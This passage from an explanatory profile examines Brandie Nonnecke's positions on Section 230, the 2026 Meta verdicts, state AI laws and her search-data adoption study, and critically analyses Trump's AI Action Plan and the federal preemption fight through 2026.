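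The technical argument shows persuasively that a court would struggle to separate recommending from displaying, but it doesn't follow that every ranking system deserves the same immunity. Nojeim and colleagues noted that a site loses protection if it helps create the unlawful content, and that the Court could decide in a later case whether a ranking algorithm ever does so. They also pointed to privacy law, competition law and the FTC's powers over deceptive practices as better ways to hold platforms accountable.

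The brief also describes engagement more favorably than Nonnecke had a year earlier, when she said in the interview that platforms exploit people's urge to "rubberneck". It calls engagement an imperfect signal that often reflects what people find useful or interesting. The two views can both be true.

On 18 May 2023, the Supreme Court declined to address Section 230 in a short unsigned opinion, because the family's complaint appeared unlikely to succeed under the Anti-Terrorism Act anyway. It set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. Google avoided a damaging ruling, but the Court did not adopt the reading that Nonnecke and the others had urged. Section 230 still faces opposition in Congress, where ten senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) in December 2025.

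### After the verdicts against Meta

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta in cases about harm to minors. The New Mexico case, which the state's attorney general brought, concerned sexual exploitation, and Meta was ordered to pay $375 million, according to IHRB's *Regulate companies, not children*. The California jury found that Meta had designed its products negligently, and that case also led to an award against YouTube.

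Nonnecke responded to the verdicts in *The recent legal victories against Big Tech are promising, but not enough*, an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation that she wrote with Allie Maloney, a policy analyst at the group. The article is undated, but it mentions the verdicts and a recent Senate proposal, so it dates from about spring 2026. Nonnecke and Maloney welcomed the rulings because the plaintiffs had treated the platforms as defective products instead of suing over particular posts, which made it harder for Meta to rely on Section 230.

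But they thought court victories were not enough. Higher courts could overturn the verdicts, and later judges could go back to treating platforms as mere hosts for other people's speech. Lawsuits also take years and come after the harm. They argued that carmakers and toymakers have to meet national safety standards, while platforms face no required safety testing before they release a product.

They therefore asked Congress for a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to minors. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) included one, but the House version at the time did not. They also named an AI framework from Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's sponsor, which combined the Senate bill with similar duties for chatbot developers. Leary (2026) made much the same case for federal legislation in *From the Courtroom to Congress*, at a Senate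 hearing on 13 May. In *Juries Are Delivering Justice and Holding Big Tech Accountable*, published by Tech Policy Press, some bereaved parents opposed a rival House bill because it would preempt state protections.

The main objection to a duty of care is that platforms might meet it by removing lawful speech. This worry had already weakened KOSA in the previous Congress. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*, a revised version limited the duty to companies with $2.5 billion in annual revenue or 150 million monthly users, amid concerns about First Amendment challenges. Democrats on the committee complained that this gutted the bill.

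Nonnecke and Maloney did not answer the objection, although the brief Nonnecke joined in 2023 raised a very similar one about liability for recommendations. The two positions are compatible if the duty covers features such as endless scrolling or weak protection against strangers contacting children. They are harder to reconcile if it covers recommendation algorithms, which the brief treated as a form of publishing but many plaintiffs now treat as part of a defective product.

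## What has she argued about state AI laws and the White House AI plan?

Since joining ARI, Nonnecke has argued that state AI laws don't discourage people from using AI, and that the federal government should not withhold money from states that pass them. She made the first argument in June 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the second a month later, in a mostly favourable analysis of President Trump's AI Action Plan. The fight over preemption (federal law overriding state law) has continued since. She has made no known public statement on the later executive order or bills, but ARI's president, Brad Carson, has strongly opposed several of them.

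### From a university to an advocacy group

The founders of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) launched it publicly in March 2024, planning to work on national security, emerging risks, and current harms such as algorithmic bias. Carson and Gastfriend (2024) wrote in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* that its money came from concerned individuals, not industry. ARI now also lists organisations among its donors, including Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. It still takes no money from for-profit companies or from outside the United States, and it describes itself as fully independent of its donors.

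By refusing corporate money, ARI avoids one obvious conflict of interest, though its donors presumably give because they like its approach to AI. ARI is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity can.

Nonnecke's move to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) changed how she publishes. Her 2022 article on platform data had to satisfy the editors of *Science*, but ARI publishes her analyses itself and can do so while a vote is approaching. Her ARI staff page lists only three pieces of work: the June 2025 study of state laws, the analysis of Trump's plan, and the article on the Meta verdicts that she wrote with Maloney. Other people at ARI usually announce its official positions, and she may not share every view in their statements on preemption.

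### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI or automated decision systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's version, released on 5 June, would instead have denied federal broadband subsidies to states that regulated AI.

The next day ARI published *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper about which state laws were at risk. Haykel thought the moratorium would probably void an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and a Utah law that requires businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI to consumers. A Texas privacy law was a harder case because it isn't about AI as such but lets people opt out of some automated profiling, so a court might have decided that it regulated AI. California's privacy rules,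 which Nonnecke helped to oversee as a state board member that year, could have faced a similar problem. New Hampshire's limits on how its own agencies use AI would probably have survived.

Haykel accepted that preemption could spare small companies high compliance costs and reduce legal confusion. But he objected that Congress would remove the state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

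Some Republicans also opposed the moratorium, and the Texas Tribune (2025) named Senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among its firmest opponents. A five-year compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the package, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

### Do state laws encourage people to use AI?

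Nonnecke's study came out eleven days before that vote. It doesn't mention the moratorium, but it addresses the claim, often made in the debate, that regulation suppresses innovation and the use of AI tools.

Nonnecke took the number of AI laws in each state from a tracker kept by the law firm Orrick. She had no state-level figures on how many people use each chatbot, so she used Google Trends, which scores states by a search term's share of all searches there. The state with the largest share scores 100, and a state with half that share scores 50. She compared the number of laws with the search scores for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

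States with more AI laws tended to have more searches for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with correlations of 0.42, 0.46 and 0.45 respectively on a scale from −1 to 1. In a straight-line model, the number of laws would account for about 18% to 21% of the variation in searches between states. If she used all 50 states, a correlation of 0.42 would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the plausible range would be wide, roughly 0.16 to 0.63. She named California, Colorado and Connecticut as states with active legislatures and high search interest. Search interest varied more among states without AI laws, and some were below average.

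She concluded that state legislation "does not hinder" public interest in these tools and "may help drive it". The data don't establish either claim.

States differ in many other ways that could explain the correlation. California has an enormous technology industry, which gives residents reasons to try chatbots and legislators reasons to regulate them. Richer and better-educated states might also search more and legislate more. Nonnecke did not report adjusting for income, education or industry. She suggested several possible explanations, including better digital infrastructure, a more active technology sector, and public trust that comes from clear rules. Only the last would mean that the laws had increased adoption.

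Widespread AI use could also lead to more AI laws, since legislators are more likely to write them where many of their constituents already use AI. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare the change in search interest after a law took effect with the trend in similar states that had no such law. Finding the same pattern for three chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three comparisons use the same states and the same count of laws.

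That count treats every law alike, so New Hampshire's rules for state agencies would count as much as a broad consumer law, although it's hard to see how the agency rules would affect whether a resident tries Claude. Searches are also an imperfect measure of use, because a regular user may open the app without searching.

Supporters of preemption mainly argue that state laws burden the companies that build AI, and even a perfect measure of chatbot use would miss much of that burden. If a California law made ChatGPT more expensive to develop, people in Wyoming would use the same more expensive product, so comparing the two states would not reveal the effect. The study is some evidence against the cruder claim that people in states with AI laws visibly lose interest in AI. It is not evidence that the laws are harmless to developers or that passing more of them would raise adoption.

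### Her reading of the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Nonnecke praised six areas of the plan and criticised a seventh. She thought many of the provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. The last column below gives the matching parts of the plan, from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

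| Feature | Nonnecke's view | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | Welcomes a "major investment" | A research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with no stated budget |
| Evaluations | Welcomes them as similar to drug approvals | Guidelines, testbeds and regular meetings of agencies |
| Infrastructure | Welcomes secure data centres and faster permits | Both, partly through weaker environmental rules |
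| Exports | Welcomes tighter controls; fears chip sales could help China | Tighter controls, plus packages of American AI for allies |
| Workforce and research | Welcomes training and shared computing power | Both |
| Severe risks | Welcomes testing for biological and chemical dangers | Testing by the Commerce Department in partnership with developers |
| Politics in funding and purchasing | Criticises both provisions | Funding limits for some states; a requirement that AI models be "objective" |

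Her summary is broadly accurate but often generous. The comparison with drug approvals is the weakest part. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but nothing in the plan would stop a company from releasing an AI model that failed an evaluation. Nonnecke also placed interpretability research, the study of how models produce their outputs, "at the heart" of the plan, although it is one of 30 headings. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that many of the plan's provisions lacked timelines, a responsible agency or a funding source.

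On exports, she worried that the administration's enthusiasm for selling American technology might extend to Nvidia's H20 chips, which are very good at running trained models. The plan doesn't mention the H20, and its export packages are for countries that join an American alliance. Her concern was reasonable, but it was about what the administration might do, not what it wrote in the plan.

Nonnecke objected most clearly to the provision on state laws. Under the plan, the Office of Management and Budget would work with agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit that funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. Nonnecke thought this could penalise states for protecting safety or civil rights, and that agencies should award money on technical merit and community need. She didn't mention the plan's qualification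 that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. The plan doesn't define "prudent", so federal officials would decide which laws qualify.

She also left out the plan's request that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work. Tech Policy Press treated that request as half of the plan's attack on state regulation.

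She also criticized the rule that agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective" and free of "top-down ideological bias". She feared that officials could use such vague wording to exclude companies they disliked or to discourage sensible safeguards. But she welcomed the disclosure of prompts and evaluations that she expected to come with the rule. The passage she quotes on disclosure isn't in the plan and probably comes from an executive order on "biased" AI that Trump signed at the same time. Unlike the plan, the order binds agencies, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained.

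Nonnecke offered no replacement wording for either provision. Most surprisingly, she did not address the plan's instruction that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. She and her Berkeley co-authors based their guidance for developers on that framework, and she had led a university initiative against disinformation. The instruction also looks like a clear case of the politicisation she was warning about.

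She also didn't mention one of the plan's firmest safety measures, which would require every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The plan calls for enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises.

### The executive order and the bills of 2026

Trump called for a single federal AI standard in November 2025, and Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had told Fox News that the idea was controversial and that the White House was looking for a version that preserved states' rights.

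On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. VanDruff and Gorecki (2025), in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, write that the order does not itself preempt any state law. It puts pressure on states through federal funding and by directing the Justice Department to challenge their laws in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025), the order affects which states can keep receiving broadband funds. It also lets agencies consider making other grants conditional on states not enacting AI laws that conflict with the president's goals. Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025), in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, expected state laws on children and on state governments' own use of AI to be spared.

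The order was very close to what Nonnecke had warned about in July, but it went further by letting agencies ask whether a state's rules conflicted with the president's policy. Under the plan, they were to ask whether the rules would make a particular grant less effective.

The White House followed the order with a proposed framework for legislation on 20 March 2026 (*The Politics of AI Regulation*, National Law Review, 2026). In a statement in MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, published for ARI, Carson called the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry". He objected that the White House wanted to ban state AI laws while urging Congress not to create new "open-ended" liability for harms to children.

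A harder case for ARI came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use, so Illinois's hiring law would probably survive. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they judge and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Independent auditors would check their compliance twice a year, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

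Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. ARI had already started running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

The draft contains many of the requirements that Nonnecke and her Berkeley co-authors wanted from Congress in 2023, including risk thresholds and independent audits for the most capable models. It also partly answers Haykel's complaint about the moratorium, since it would replace the state rules with federal ones. ARI could reply that AI changes a lot in three years and that states need to be free to respond to unforeseen problems. Nonnecke hasn't said publicly whether she would give up some state powers to get those federal rules.

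In September the Senate was working on its own version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to override state AI laws. The bill would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

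### One national rule or many state ones

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has argued for a national rule in Congress several times. In September 2025, he told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to act promptly on a national framework, and that getting this wrong could damage small businesses, economic growth and national security (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, also argues that differing state laws raise costs and slow innovation.

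The argument is strongest for small companies that sell AI software nationwide, because they must follow the law in every state where they have customers. Companies may also find it simplest to follow the strictest large state's laws everywhere, which lets California's legislature set rules for people who can't vote there.

The number of bills, which supporters often cite, exaggerates the problem because companies only have to comply with bills that pass. FREOPP, a free-market think tank, counted 1,561 AI-related bills in 45 states by March 2026. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, looked at the state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found a growing consensus instead of a confusing patchwork. Similar laws can still mean separate paperwork in each state, but that costs much less than contradictory rules.

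Nicol Turner Lee, a technology policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, agrees with Thierer that Congress should set national standards, but they disagree about what states should be able to do until then. In a comment collected by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), she warned that in the meantime "a blanket preemption would halt oversight on privacy and civil rights". According to a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a temporary preemption would give Congress space to write a good law while existing laws continued to apply.

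Congress has failed to pass PATA since 2022, which supports Turner Lee's objection. Companies that no longer faced state rules would also have less reason to accept federal ones. Her objection is weaker against a bill like Obernolte and Trahan's, which would introduce federal rules at the same time as it displaced state ones. But a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, argued in Fortune (2026) that linking the two is also risky, because the dispute over preemption could block safety rules that would otherwise pass.

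Nonnecke is not known to have replied to Thierer. Her adoption study comes closest, but it doesn't address his point about costs. Congress would learn much more from figures on what startups spend to comply with state AI laws, and on whether any have delayed or withdrawn products because of them, than it can from search data.
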